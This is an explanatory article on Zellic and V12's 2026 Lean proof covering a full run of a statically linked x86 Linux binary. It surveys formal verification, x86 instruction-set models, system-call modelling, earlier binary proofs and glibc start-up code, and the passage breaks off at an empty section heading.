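# The Zellic and V12 machine-checked proof of a complete x86 Linux program

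## What Zellic and V12 announced

On October 30, 2026, the security firm Zellic published a proof about every run of one Linux program, from when the operating system loads it to when it exits. Zellic made the proof with V12, an AI security product it launched a year earlier that now goes by its own name. A computer has checked every step. The proof concerns the machine instructions in the compiled file, for the 64-bit version of x86, the instruction set of most desktop and server processors. It shows that every run that reaches the program's own code ends in a way that a formal statement specifies in advance. The theorem allows for runs that fail earlier, during start-up, and it depends on assumptions about the processor and the operating system.

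This work belongs to formal verification, the branch of computer science in which people prove mathematically that a system has a stated property in every case their model of it allows. Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare developed its first systematic methods in the late 1960s. For most of the time since, it has remained a specialist field because the proofs were laborious.

Malte Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) presents the result as "what we believe to be the first published machine-checked proof" to cover, from start to finish, a Linux process running "a statically linked 64-bit x86 glibc binary". It later repeats the claim with the qualifier "to the best of our knowledge". The qualifier is appropriate because nobody can confirm that no earlier proof exists. The claim is also narrow. It covers only published work, and companies may have earlier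 proofs they kept private. It specifies x86 and glibc (the C library of most Linux systems), which distinguishes the result from the proofs in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), published eight days earlier, about programs for RISC-V, a simpler instruction set. People had also proved properties of single functions in machine code long before 2026, so the claim to be first depends largely on the proof covering the whole run.

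### Testing and proof

In *AlphaProof Code*, a paper on verifying the Signal messenger's code, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) note that confidence in software today comes mainly from testing, bug finding and code review. All three can miss bugs. A proof, they write, rules out every bug or attack that would violate the proven property.

A small function shows the difference. It comes from CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, and Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, print it beside a copy in a formal language. The function takes a lower bound `lo`, an upper bound `hi` and a step, and returns how many numbers the range contains. Going from 0 up to but not including 10 in steps of 3 gives 0, 3, 6 and 9, so the answer is 4. When the step is positive and `lo` is below `hi`, the function computes

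`1 + (hi - 1 - lo) / step`

and drops any remainder from the division. A tester picks some inputs, works out the right answers by other means, and compares. But each of the three inputs is a 64-bit number, which makes 2^192 combinations, about 6 × 10^57. Ten thousand tests and ten billion tests are equally close to nothing beside that.

A proof covers all the combinations at once because its argument doesn't depend on the particular values of `lo`, `hi` and `step`. The number `lo + k × step` is in the range exactly when it is at most `hi - 1`, or equivalently when `k` is at most `(hi - 1 - lo) / step`. So `k` can be any whole number from 0 up to that quotient rounded down, and the number of possible values is the rounded quotient plus one.

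This depends on arithmetic working as it does on paper, which processor arithmetic doesn't quite do. Let `lo` be the lowest signed 64-bit number, −2^63, and `hi` the highest, 2^63 − 1. Then `hi - 1 - lo` is 2^64 − 2, which is too large for a signed 64-bit number. A version of the function in signed arithmetic would typically wrap round to −2 and, with a step of 1, return a count of −1. (The real code uses unsigned arithmetic, where the value fits.) Testing the signed version on ranges like 0 to 10 would never reveal the error, but anyone trying to prove it correct would get stuck on that subtraction, because they would have to show that the result always fits.

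Andrews and Zhang had AI agents do this across CPython, function by function, which led to 418 bug reports. About 55 of these were for faults that let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. Before anyone tried to prove anything about a copied function, the agents tested it against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, because a proof about the copy is worth little if the original behaves differently. Zellic's proof similarly depends on a model of a processor and an operating system.

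### Proof assistants

The argument about ranges takes a paragraph. A comparable argument about a whole program in machine code has to account for every instruction, and no human reader would get through it without missing something. People therefore write such proofs in a proof assistant, a program that provides a formal language for statements and proofs and checks the proofs mechanically. Rocq and Isabelle are two long-established ones. Zellic and V12 used Lean, which is also a programming language. A complete theorem in Lean can be as short as this:

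```
theorem double_even (n : Nat) : (n + n) % 2 = 0 := by omega
```

The text before the `:=` is the statement that, for every natural number n, dividing n + n by 2 leaves no remainder. The text after it is the proof, here a call to `omega`, a procedure included with Lean that searches for proofs about whole-number arithmetic. Any proof `omega` finds goes to the proof checker, the small part of Lean that accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules of the logic. A fault in `omega` might make the search fail or waste time, but it would not let a false statement past the checker.

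That division of labour matters a great deal once language models write the proofs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proof scripts is among the best uses of a language model because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. The checker cannot establish whether the proved statement is the one anybody wanted. Someone could misstate the property and prove the misstatement, and the checker would accept the proof. Kleppmann expects the hard part of verification to become writing the specification, the formal statement of what the program is supposed to do or never do.

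Proofs about programs must also deal with loops, which may repeat any number of times, so nobody can check the runs one by one. The usual solution is an invariant, a statement that holds each time execution passes a given point. *Anatomy of a Lean Proof for Software Engineers* (2026) gives a textbook-sized example, a simple automaton (a machine with a fixed number of states) that does binary addition. The Lean text contains a specification, an implementation and a proof that relies on an invariant of the automaton's run. The base case shows that the invariant holds at the start, and the inductive step shows that if it holds after some number of steps, it also holds after one more, so the proof covers inputs of every length.

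Until recently people did all of this by hand, and the standard example of the effort involved is seL4, a small operating system kernel that had 8,700 lines of C in 2009. According to Kleppmann, proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or 23 lines of proof and half a working day for each line of code. For most software, that much work costs more than the bugs do. In December 2025, Kleppmann predicted that AI would lower the cost enough to make verification ordinary practice.

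### Source code, binaries and the C library

The seL4 proof of 2009 was about C source code, while Zellic's is about a binary, the file of machine instructions that a compiler produces from source code and that the processor runs. For example, a C function that adds two whole numbers may read `int add(int a, int b) { return a + b; }`. A compiler for 64-bit x86 can turn that into four bytes, `8d 04 37 c3` in hexadecimal notation. The first three encode one instruction, which adds the contents of two registers (storage slots in the processor) and puts the result in a third. The last byte encodes the return to the code that called the function. These bytes don't record the names `a` and `b` or the fact that the values were whole numbers; the instructions only operate on bit patterns in registers. Leip works at this level to reduce what has to be trusted, since a proof about the binary holds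 whether or not the compiler had bugs.

Most of what a program does when it runs comes from code that its author didn't write. A C programmer who wants to print a line calls `printf`, whose code is in the C library, a collection of ready-made functions for start-up, memory allocation, input and output, and other tasks. A Linux process can compute in its own memory, but to read input or obtain more memory it must make a system call, which is a request to the Linux kernel. The library's functions normally make these calls. Library code also runs before the program's own first function, `main`, to set things up.

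Most Linux programs use the GNU C library, glibc. On its page for GNU C Library's *memrchr.c*, the Debian project counts about 1.07 million lines of C in version 2.43 and 238,000 lines of assembly, the textual form of machine instructions. A smaller and simpler alternative is musl. A single program uses only a fraction of either library, but a proof about a complete run has to account for the part it uses.

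How the library reaches the program depends on linking, the stage after compilation that joins separate pieces of code. With dynamic linking, the binary holds only the names of the library functions it needs, and a loader finds the library's own file at start-up and makes the connections. With static linking, the linker copies the needed library code into the binary. This makes the file larger, but it then contains nearly all the instructions that a run can execute, so anyone reasoning about the entire run can work from one fixed file. Zellic and V12 took on the static case, and their model covers only statically linked programs, although most Linux software links to glibc dynamically.

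### Zellic and V12

Zellic and V12 both started with work far removed from glibc. Zellic's founders set up the firm because they found the security audits available to blockchain companies in 2021 slow, expensive and apt to miss obvious bugs. In *Our Work*, the firm describes its background as traditional information security and competitive hacking, and lists the Solana Foundation and LayerZero among its clients. By 2025 it had completed more than 1,000 audits and owned Code4rena, which runs public competitions to find bugs in clients' code.

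Zellic introduced V12 on September 25, 2025, as an "autonomous Solidity auditor", according to its newsletter (Zellic, 2025). Solidity is the main language for smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. V12 combined language models with static analysis (examining code without running it). Zellic entered it in six bug-hunting competitions, where it found 25 vulnerabilities, two of which the judges rated high severity. In another trial, it found the flaw behind a $5 million theft in March 2025 through a contract of the trading service 1inch. The contract performed an addition without checking for overflow, so an attacker could choose a length so large that the sum pointed to the wrong place in memory. This error, which several audits had missed, is similar to the faulty subtraction in the range example. Zellic still told customers not to treat V12 as a replacement for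 a proper audit, saying that AI could not find all bugs.

V12 has since expanded beyond Solidity. The current documentation, on its own site, describes it as a security agent for code in Rust, C++, JavaScript, Kotlin and other languages. It writes and runs an exploit for each suspected flaw, and drops the finding if the exploit fails. If the exploit works, V12 proposes a repair and runs the same exploit against the repaired code.

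The current relationship between Zellic and V12 is less clear. Zellic first offered V12 as one of its services, on Zellic's own web domain. Leip refers to "Zellic and V12" as two parties but calls the work an "ongoing internal collaboration", which suggests that they are still part of the same organization or closely tied. V12 may now be a separate company or a Zellic team with its own brand.

The verification project is an odd but useful fit with V12's product, which looks for bugs. A working exploit proves that a bug exists, but when V12 finds nothing, the customer learns only that V12 found nothing. Leip says of bug-hunting in general that a method for securing software should offer more than the report that "our method failed to find a bug". Zellic already had some experience with formal verification, having verified components of Plonky2, a system for producing cryptographic proofs,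 for a client called Lighter.

### The project and its release

Leip says bug-hunting is no longer enough because recent AI models have greatly increased both the amount of software that needs securing and how confident people need to be that no vulnerabilities remain. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, which appeared five days after Zellic's announcement, supports this. A single automated run validated 948 Linux flaws that could let a user with limited rights gain greater control of the machine, at a cost of $1.2 million, or less than $1,300 a flaw. OpenAI also found that stronger models find more vulnerabilities, so a clean report from this year's model is weak evidence that next year's model will find nothing.

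Zellic and V12 have three goals: to cover as much important software as possible, to make the trusted base as small as possible, and to verify software with reasonable effort. The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof to hold of the real system but that the proof itself does not establish. Working on binaries helps with the first two goals, because code in any language, from any compiler, ends up as machine code. It makes the third harder, because a proof about machine code is longer than one about the source. Leip acknowledges this and calls the binary the right level, provided that people can in practice prove what they want there at scale. The October release is best read as a first test of that condition.

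Zellic and V12 began work in mid-September 2026, about six weeks before the announcement. They planned from the start to combine frontier AI models with guidance from human experts, and to build a framework that others could reuse for other programs. The seL4 proof took much longer, but it established that an entire kernel meets its specification, which is a much stronger kind of result than a security property of one program.

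Zellic released the material as a research preview in a public code repository. The preview includes an execution model, which formally defines in Lean the machine's state and how each instruction and system call changes it. The model handles single-threaded, statically linked programs loaded at a fixed memory address. The preview also provides a vocabulary for writing statements about such programs, so that people can express "the program never does this" without starting from bits and registers each time. It contains proofs of some statements about particular binaries, including the theorem about complete runs. Leip reports that the project has also built substantial machinery for constructing proofs.

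The announcement promised a series of posts over the following weeks. One more by Leip has appeared on Zellic's research page, about `memrchr`, a glibc function that finds the last occurrence of a given byte in a block of memory. According to its summary line, formal verification helped to identify bugs in glibc's implementations of the function "but also to prove that these are the only bugs". V12 or a good human auditor might also have found the bugs, but proving that there are no others requires specifying what `memrchr` should return and showing that each implementation meets that specification on every input except those that trigger the known bugs.

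## How an x86 processor and a Linux process are modelled

A proof about every run of a program needs an exact definition of a run. The definition starts with the machine's state, which is everything that can affect what the program does next. For an ordinary program on a 64-bit x86 processor, the state includes the memory, sixteen 64-bit general-purpose registers, and the instruction pointer `rip`, which holds the address of the next instruction. It also includes the flags, which are single bits that record facts about recent results, such as whether the last one was zero.

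*Formally Verified Big Step Semantics out of x86-64 Binaries* (Roessle, Verbeek and Ravindran, 2019) represents the machine state in Isabelle as three functions, which map register names to bits, 64-bit addresses to bytes, and flag names to true or false. The memory function has a value at all 2^64 addresses, although no computer has that much memory. A model in which programs can crash by touching forbidden memory therefore also needs a record of the addresses that the process may use.

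The second ingredient is a step function, which takes a state and returns the next one. It fetches the bytes at the address in `rip`, decodes them into an instruction and applies the rule for that instruction. Repeating it gives a run:

```
run(0, x)     = x
run(n + 1, x) = run(n, step(x))
```

Running a program for a + b steps gives the same state as running it for a steps and then for b more. Proofs about machine code constantly rely on this to join facts proved separately about short stretches of code. The step function is usually also a program that simulates the processor when the registers hold actual numbers, so people can test it against a real one. They can also use the same definition to prove theorems in which the register values are unknown.

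### A write, a comparison and a jump

Dasgupta, Park and colleagues (2019), in *A Complete Formal Semantics of x86-64 User-Level Instruction Set Architecture*, use a small function that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to N. These three consecutive instructions come from its assembly code:

```
movl %eax, -8(%rbp)    # write the number in eax to memory
cmpl $0, -8(%rbp)      # compare the number in memory with 0
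jle  L2                # if it is 0 or less, jump to L2
```

The name `eax` refers to the lower 32 bits of the register `rax`, and `-8(%rbp)` means the memory that starts 8 bytes below the address in the register `rbp`. Suppose that `eax` holds 3, `rbp` holds 5000, and the first instruction is at address 1000. The three instructions are 3, 4 and 2 bytes long. The registers `rax` and `rbp` keep their values throughout, and the rest of the state changes like this:

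| | `rip` | Bytes at 4992 to 4995 | Zero flag | Sign flag | Overflow flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1000 | anything | anything | anything | anything |
| After `movl` | 1003 | 03 00 00 00 | as before | as before | as before |
| After `cmpl` | 1007 | 03 00 00 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After `jle` | 1009 | 03 00 00 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The write splits the 32-bit number 3 into four bytes and stores the least significant one first. The comparison subtracts 0 from 3 and keeps only the flags. The result is neither zero nor negative, so the zero and sign flags are both 0. The jump reads the flags and changes only `rip`. It goes to L2 if the zero flag is 1 or if the sign and overflow flags differ. Neither condition holds, so execution continues with the next instruction, at 1009. If `eax` had held 0, the zero flag would have been 1 and `rip` would have become 1020, the address of L2.

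The rule needs the overflow flag because signed arithmetic can wrap around, which is also what broke the range function. To compare −2^31 with 1, the processor subtracts 1 from −2^31, the lowest signed 32-bit number, and the result wraps around to a large positive number. The sign flag is 0, as if −2^31 were the larger number. But the overflow flag is 1, so the flags differ and the jump correctly treats −2^31 as smaller.

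In a proof, `eax` holds an unknown N instead of 3. The first two steps work as before, except that the flags are now formulas in N. At the jump, the proof splits into two cases, N ≤ 0 and N > 0. The second case enters a loop, so the proof needs an invariant. Dasgupta and colleagues' invariant is that a loop starting with A in the counter and B in the running total ends with 0 in the counter and B + A(A + 1)/2 in the total, provided that this sum is below 2^31. One pass changes the counter to A − 1 and the total to B + A. Since B + A + (A − 1)A/2 equals B + A(A + 1)/2, the invariant for A − 1 implies the invariant for A. An automatic verifier took a minute to check that the assembly code computes N(N + 1)/2.

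### Why x86 is harder to model than RISC-V

RISC-V has about 300 instructions and 150 registers, according to *Bringing ISA semantics to Lean and Lean-MLIR* (Stefanesco, 2025). In *sail-x86*, Ueyama and Shinagawa (2026) counted 4,218 instructions in the February 2026 edition of Intel's x86 manual. They counted each operand width and encoding separately, so comparing the two figures somewhat overstates the difference. Still, an x86 model needs many more rules than a RISC-V model, and the rules are less regular.

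Most RISC-V instructions have the same length, but an x86 instruction can take anywhere from 1 to 15 bytes, and its end can only be found by reading it byte by byte. The comparison in the example is encoded as `83 7d f8 00`. If `rip` pointed to the second of these bytes, the processor would decode `7d f8`, a valid conditional jump backwards. A proof about a binary therefore has to show that execution only reaches the intended starting points. In the RISC-V model that Ueyama and Shinagawa describe, one function decodes the bytes into a regular data structure and another executes it. They gave up this separation for x86 because the data structure would have been as irregular as the instructions.

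RISC-V also has no such flags. Its conditional branches compare two registers and jump in a single instruction. On x86, a comparison sets flags that a later conditional jump reads, and most arithmetic instructions overwrite them. In the model of Roessle and colleagues, a 32-bit subtraction updates the destination register and five flags. The model does the subtraction with 33 bits so that the extra bit can supply the carry flag.

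Intel leaves certain flags or result bits undefined for some instructions, and processors differ in how they set them. In *libLISA*, Craaijo, Verbeek and Ravindran (2024) built a seven-instruction function that exploits this. It rotates a byte by nine places, which leaves the overflow flag undefined, and then makes system call 60, which ends the program on Linux, only if that flag is 1. With 0x80 as input, an AMD 3900X makes the call and the program ends, while an Intel Xeon Silver 4110 never makes it and the program continues.

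There are two ways to model behaviour that Intel's manual leaves undefined. Dasgupta and colleagues use a special value that can turn out to be anything in the permitted range, so a theorem proved with it holds on every processor that follows the manual. Craaijo and colleagues measure what each processor does and produce a separate model for it. The first approach gives more general theorems, but it cannot prove a program correct if the program depends on what real chips do in these cases. Ueyama and Shinagawa found that Linux itself relies on such undefined behaviour.

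Variants of one instruction can also differ unexpectedly. The instruction `movsd` copies 64 bits into a 128-bit vector register. If the bits come from another register, the upper half of the destination keeps its old contents, but if they come from memory, the upper half becomes zero. Similarly, writing to the lower 32 bits of a general-purpose register clears the upper 32, but writing to the lowest 8 or 16 bits leaves the rest unchanged.

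Vector registers hold several numbers, and one instruction operates on all of them at once. Intel has widened these registers from 128 bits in the SSE extension to 256 in AVX and 512 in AVX-512, which has thirty-two of them. AVX-512 also has masks, which select the elements that an instruction may change; the others either keep their old values or become zero. The same operation can come in three register widths, with or without a mask, and with operands in registers or memory. A model for glibc programs can't leave out AVX-512, because glibc uses it even for comparing strings.

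### System calls without a model of the kernel

These rules don't define what happens at a `syscall` instruction, which hands control to the Linux kernel. In principle, one could model the whole processor, load a real kernel into the model and continue step by step, but a proof about a small program would then also have to cover the kernel, which has millions of lines of code.

From the program's side, the kernel only makes a few changes to the state. If a program calls `read` for up to 100 bytes of input, the kernel returns a number in `rax`. A positive number is the number of bytes placed in the program's buffer, zero means that the input has ended, and a negative number is an error code. A model can describe these possible outcomes without describing how the kernel produces them. It doesn't specify which outcome will occur or which bytes will arrive, so one state can have many possible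 successors, and the proof has to hold for all of them.

Mathematically, this can take two forms. The step function can become a relation between a state and each of its permitted successors, or the state can include an extra component that contains everything the outside world will supply, with the theorem proved for every value of that component. In either form, allowing too many results is safer than allowing too few. Including results that Linux never returns makes the proof harder, but the theorem still covers every real run. If the model leaves out a result that Linux does return, such as a `read` that delivers fewer bytes than requested, the theorem fails to cover some real runs. Leip's theorem narrows the possibilities in one place by assuming that the kernel never refuses a request for memory.

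### The word-count proof of 2014

A group at the University of Texas at Austin was the first to do this for x86, in 2014. *Simulation and Formal Verification of x86 Machine-Code Programs that make System Calls*, by Goel, Hunt and colleagues, built on several person-years of work on an x86 model in ACL2, a proof assistant based on the programming language Lisp. The model had about 40,000 lines, including proofs about the model itself. It covered 121 instructions and could run most programs that used only whole numbers, at up to 3.3 million instructions a second.

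Goel and colleagues wanted the same model to run programs and support proofs, but system calls made that awkward. When the model runs a program, it can pass each system call to the real operating system and use the result. The code that does this isn't a mathematical function, because the same call can return different results at different times. If ACL2 treated it as one, someone could prove that a call returns one value and later prove that it returns another. That contradiction would make every statement provable, including false ones.

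Goel and colleagues therefore gave the model two modes. In the execution mode, `syscall` calls the real operating system. In the logical mode, used for proofs, the state has an extra field, `env`, that represents the outside world. It contains part of a file system and an "oracle", which supplies facts that don't follow from the files, such as the number that the operating system assigns to a newly opened file, which depends on how many files the process has already opened. Because the contents of `env` can be unknown, a theorem can cover any input file. According to their conference slides, the provable theorems about system calls state that a call returns a specific value given a particular environment. The model supported eight calls, including `read`, `write`, `open` and `close`.

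All instructions except `syscall` have the same definition in both modes. For `syscall`, the group needed the modes to agree whenever `env` matches the real environment. They checked this by reviewing the code and comparing runs, but did not prove it. They checked the rest of the model by running compiled programs on it and on a real processor and comparing the results. The largest run they report, of a program that solves logic puzzles, executed 9,142,833,444 instructions with no difference in registers or memory.

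#### The program

Goel and colleagues verified a program from Kernighan and Ritchie's C textbook that counts the characters, words and lines in its input. GCC compiled it to 50 machine instructions, totalling 166 bytes. The textbook version reads each character with the C library function `getchar`. Because glibc's `getchar` used AVX instructions, which the model didn't support, they wrote a replacement that makes a `read` system call for one byte at a time. They also made the program treat `#` as the end of the input.

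The specification consists of three short functions that compute the correct counts from a string of characters. The one for characters adds 1 for each character before the `#` and works modulo 2^32, because the program keeps its count in 32 bits. By this specification, the right count for an input of exactly 2^32 characters is zero. The theorem has the form

`pre(x) ⟹ halted(run(c, x)) and post(x, run(c, x))`

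for every state x. The precondition `pre` says that the program is in memory at its expected address, that `rip` points to its first instruction, and that the stack (the region where functions keep their local variables) can't grow over the code. It also says that standard input is open for reading and contains a `#` somewhere ahead. Without the `#`, the program would never stop. The postcondition `post` says that the three counts in memory match the specification.

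The theorem states that the program stops after exactly c steps. The value of c depends on the input, because a newline, a space and a letter lead through different branches of the loop and so take different numbers of instructions. To calculate it, Goel and colleagues wrote a "clock function" that goes through the input and adds up the instructions for each character. The proof about the loop is by induction on the clock's value. If the next character is a newline, the proof shows that after the instructions for it have run, execution is back at the top of the loop, all the loop's preconditions hold again, and the counts have changed as the specification requires. The induction hypothesis then covers the rest of the input. The other kinds of character are handled the same way. A separate theorem covers execution from the first instruction to the top of the loop, and c is the number of steps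 in that part plus the number in the loop.

The proof never uses the value of a byte that `read` delivers. The model of `read` specifies only that one byte arrives from `env` or that an error occurs, so the proof covers every possible byte. Goel and colleagues also proved that the program changes no memory outside its stack. The verification took about 8,000 lines of ACL2, or 160 for each machine instruction, and ACL2 generated at least half of them itself. Without a library of reusable facts about memory, it would have taken 20,000 lines.

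Of the early work, this is the most similar to Zellic's result. It is stronger in one respect, because it proves exactly what the program computes and not only that its runs end in a permitted way. But it starts in the program's own code, with no library start-up before it, and glibc had to be removed to make the proof possible. It also assumes that no other process changes the input file during the run. Leip similarly assumes that nothing outside the process interferes with it.

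### Later models and how people tested them

The biggest weakness of the 2014 model was its coverage, and two groups tried to improve it in 2019. Both built on Strata, a system by Stefan Heule and colleagues that learns rules for instructions from a processor. Strata starts with handwritten rules for a few dozen instructions. For each new instruction, it searches for a sequence of known ones that gives the same results as the instruction on a set of test inputs. When it finds two such sequences, an automatic solver either proves them equivalent or produces an input on which they differ, which becomes another test.

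Dasgupta and colleagues translated Strata's rules into K, a framework that generates an interpreter and a verifier from the definition of a language. The rules covered about 60% of the instructions they wanted. They tried to extend Strata's rules to more instructions, but it added 70 in twenty minutes and then no others in two days. They wrote the remaining 40% by hand from Intel's manual, and the whole project took eight person-months. The model has 3,155 instruction variants, counting the addition of two registers separately from the addition of a register and a constant. It includes vector instructions up to 256 bits.

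They ran each instruction on more than 7,000 inputs, both in the model and on Intel Xeon processors. They then ran 1,548 small programs from GCC's own test suite and compared the states after every instruction. All the states matched, although the programs used only about 30% of the instruction variants. The tests on single instructions revealed errors in Strata and in Intel's manual. For example, the manual implied that one vector shift depends on the lower 100 bits of a register, while the processor uses 128. Intel acknowledged the mistakes.

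The K model works on assembly text and has no decoder, so proofs in it do not apply directly to the bytes of a binary. It also has no rules for exceptions such as division by zero, and it replaces C library functions like `malloc` with descriptions of what they do.

Roessle and colleagues brought 1,625 instruction variants into Isabelle. Unusually, each of their tests is a theorem. They ran an instruction on a real Skylake processor, recorded the states before and after, and had Isabelle prove that the model makes the same change. Each theorem holds for any choice of registers, so it covers many concrete cases. They tested 886 variants with 6,630 cases each, almost 5.9 million in total. Two variants failed, the forms of `movss` and `movsd` that read from memory, because of the quirk described above. Strata had learned only the register forms, and the team had assumed that the memory forms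 would behave the same way. They corrected both by hand.

That leaves 739 variants untested. Most are floating-point instructions, whose arithmetic the model does not define exactly. It includes only some general laws, such as that adding zero changes nothing. The model too relies on other software to turn the binary's bytes into instructions.

Later work shows that testing on this scale still misses errors and omissions. Craaijo and colleagues used their tool to search possible byte sequences on five processors, without using an existing list of instructions. It found about 118,000 groups of instructions on each and worked out rules for roughly 88% of them. Comparing the results with the K model exposed errors in the model, as well as 11,152 groups that match none of its variants.

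The most complete model so far came out in November 2026, shortly after Zellic's announcement. Ueyama and Shinagawa had Anthropic's Claude translate Intel's manual into Sail, a language for describing instruction sets. Most of the work took about four weeks, and the result covers 4,043 of the 4,218 instructions, including AVX-512. By the same count, the K model covers 39% and the current ACL2 model 28%, and neither includes AVX-512.

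Zellic and V12 had Claude write a test against real hardware for each new instruction. The test for addition, for instance, uses 900 pairs of numbers at each of four widths. The expected answers always come from the processor, because if Claude had misread the manual, its tests would repeat the mistake. Zellic and V12 also started Linux and Windows 95 on the processor model, which revealed errors in exceptions and memory management that the tests of single instructions had missed. The model describes only one processor core and leaves floating-point arithmetic to outside code.

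### The scope of the Zellic and V12 model

Zellic and V12 wrote their own x86 model in Lean, where at least one other, Kraken, also exists. A model for proofs about particular programs can omit any of the 4,218 instructions that those programs never reach. If a run reaches an omitted instruction, the model has no next state and the run gets stuck, which Leip's theorem permits only during start-up. The model must still include the AVX-512 instructions that glibc runs before `main`.

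The model covers 64-bit userspace, meaning ordinary programs rather than the kernel, so it leaves out a large part of the architecture. Ueyama and Shinagawa needed rules for page tables, interrupts and virtual machines before they could start an operating system, but a userspace model can leave these to the kernel. The model also omits the older 16-bit and 32-bit modes in which x86 processors can still run.

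The Zellic and V12 model covers only single-threaded programs, which for now excludes most servers and browsers. Multiple threads are harder to model because their instructions can interleave in any order, and each processor core can delay its writes to memory, so that they reach other cores late. The number of possible runs grows enormously, and a run can no longer be described simply as one state after another. The models by Goel, Dasgupta, Roessle and their colleagues also leave out multithreading.

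The model covers only non-PIE programs. A PIE, or position-independent executable, is a program whose code works at any address. Linux can load it at a different, random address each time, so attackers can't know in advance where a useful piece of code will be. The linker prepares a non-PIE program for one fixed address, and its instructions are always loaded there.

Knowing the addresses in advance makes proofs considerably easier. When a program writes to memory, the proof must show that the write doesn't damage the code or unrelated data. If the addresses are known numbers, the proof can just compare them. If they depend on an unknown starting point, each comparison becomes an inequality that has to hold for every possible starting point, including those where an address might wrap round. Goel and colleagues describe this kind of reasoning as tedious and built part of their library to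 automate it. Proofs about non-PIE programs still need some of it, because Linux normally places the stack at a random address.

Many Linux distributions now build their programs as PIE by default, so the model doesn't apply to those files as they are. Someone with the source code can often rebuild a program as a static, non-PIE binary, but the proof would then cover the rebuilt file, not the one most people run.

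## What happens between loading the program and its exit

The C program `int main(void) { return 0; }` compiles to two x86 instructions, one that sets the return value to zero and one that returns. Linking it statically with glibc produces a file of several hundred kilobytes, and running it executes thousands of other instructions before and after those two. Leip's theorem covers all of them, from `execve`, the system call that loads the program, to `exit_group`, the system call that ends the process.

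### Loading the file

`execve` puts a new program into an existing process. The process keeps its number and many other attributes, so Ubuntu's manual page *execve* calls it misleading to describe this as starting a new process. The kernel discards the old program's memory and every thread except the one that made the call, so the new program starts with a single thread. Signals that the old program ignored stay ignored. Its open files normally stay open, so the shell or other caller decides in advance whether the new program's output goes to a terminal, a file or another program. The proof must hold in all of these situations except any that the theorem rules out by assumption.

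The file is in ELF, the standard format for Linux binaries. Its program headers specify which bytes of the file go to which addresses, and whether the program may read, write or execute that memory. For global variables without an initial value, the file specifies only a size, and the kernel supplies zeros. The program is static, so the kernel jumps to the entry address in the file without first running a dynamic loader.

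Loading the program gives a proof its starting state. Since the program is non-PIE, its code and global variables are at known addresses with known contents. The permissions also help because a stray write to the code crashes the program instead of silently changing its instructions.

The kernel also builds the initial stack, where it passes information to the program. Suppose someone runs `./count notes.txt` with a single environment variable, `HOME=/root`. When the first instruction runs, the stack pointer `rsp` holds the address of the first row here:

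| Address | Contents |
|---|---|
| `rsp` | 2, the number of arguments |
| `rsp + 8` | address of the text `./count` |
| `rsp + 16` | address of the text `notes.txt` |
| `rsp + 24` | 0, which ends the arguments |
| `rsp + 32` | address of the text `HOME=/root` |
| `rsp + 40` | 0, which ends the environment |
| `rsp + 48` onwards | the auxiliary vector |

The auxiliary vector is a list of number pairs, each with a code and a value. It gives the program the address of its own program headers, the page size, the address of 16 random bytes, and other facts that only the kernel has.

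glibc has to find this list before it can read it. The code in GNU C Library's *libc-start.c* calculates where the environment starts from the number of arguments, then steps through the environment until it reaches a zero. The auxiliary vector starts right after that. This is a loop, and the caller decides how often it repeats. According to Ubuntu, a single string can take up 128 kB, and all arguments and environment strings together up to 6 MiB if the stack limit is high enough. Nobody could go through all possible environments, so the proof needs an invariant even here: every entry that the loop has passed is nonzero, and the zero that ends the list is still ahead.

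#### The vDSO

The kernel also maps the vDSO (virtual dynamic shared object), a small piece of its own code, into the process. The vDSO contains routines for a few frequent requests, such as reading the clock. These routines run inside the process, which avoids the time an ordinary system call takes to switch the processor into kernel mode and back.

The vDSO complicates a proof because it is executable code supplied by the kernel rather than the binary, and its bytes may differ between kernel versions. It affects the run even if the program never reads the clock. The vDSO is a small ELF file with a table of names, which glibc searches during start-up for routines it can use, and the steps of that search depend on the table's contents. If the kernel supplies no vDSO, glibc uses ordinary system calls instead. Leip's theorem assumes either no vDSO or the one from the test system, so the proof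 can treat the table as known data.

### glibc's start-up code

The first instructions of the program read the number of arguments and round the stack pointer down to a multiple of 16, because some vector instructions crash on addresses that aren't multiples of 16. Next they call `__libc_start_main`, which does most of the preparation and then calls `main`.

Even these few instructions depend on what the kernel leaves in the registers. By convention, `rdx` holds the address of the dynamic loader's clean-up function, which runs at exit. A static program has no such loader, so `rdx` should be zero. glibc checks only whether the value is zero. It would register any other value as a function and jump to it at exit. The model must therefore specify the register's initial value, and the proof has to carry that fact forward to the check.

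For a static, non-PIE program on x86, the main steps then follow in this order:

```
_dl_aux_init         read the auxiliary vector
__tunables_init      read glibc's settings from the environment
init_cpu_features    identify the processor
apply_irel           choose versions of library routines
__libc_setup_tls     set up thread-local storage
(guards)             set up two random values for security
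__libc_init_first    further initialization of the library
call_init            run constructors
main
```

The order of the early steps matters because each needs results from the ones before it. For example, in static programs, glibc used to identify the processor before it read its settings, so users couldn't override the result. Poyarekar's patch, *Delay initialization of CPU features struct in static binaries* (Sourceware, 2017), moved the identification to after glibc reads the settings but before it chooses the routines.

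#### Tunables and processor features

Tunables are settings that let users change how glibc behaves without recompiling anything. Users put them in the environment variable `GLIBC_TUNABLES`, for example to change how memory allocation works or to make glibc ignore some processor feature. At start-up, glibc compares the name of each environment variable with `GLIBC_TUNABLES` and parses the value if the names match.

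Leip's theorem assumes that nobody has set any tunables. This removes the parser from the proof, but the search through the environment remains, because glibc must still check whether the GLIBC_TUNABLES variable is present. The assumption also means that the theorem wouldn't cover security bugs triggered by setting this variable. In 2023, the security firm Qualys found that a malformed value could overflow a buffer in glibc, which let ordinary users gain full control of many Linux systems.

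glibc identifies the processor with the `cpuid` instruction, which returns the manufacturer, the model and a bit for each of many features, such as AVX-512. It also checks whether the operating system saves the wide vector registers when switching between programs, because using them would otherwise be unsafe. glibc uses the cache sizes, which also come from `cpuid`, to decide when to switch methods for copying large blocks.

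Leip assumes the specific processor of the development machine, so the results of `cpuid` are fixed numbers and each of the many decisions that glibc bases on them has only one outcome. A proof that left these results unknown would have to follow every combination of processor features that leads to different behaviour.

#### Choosing versions of routines

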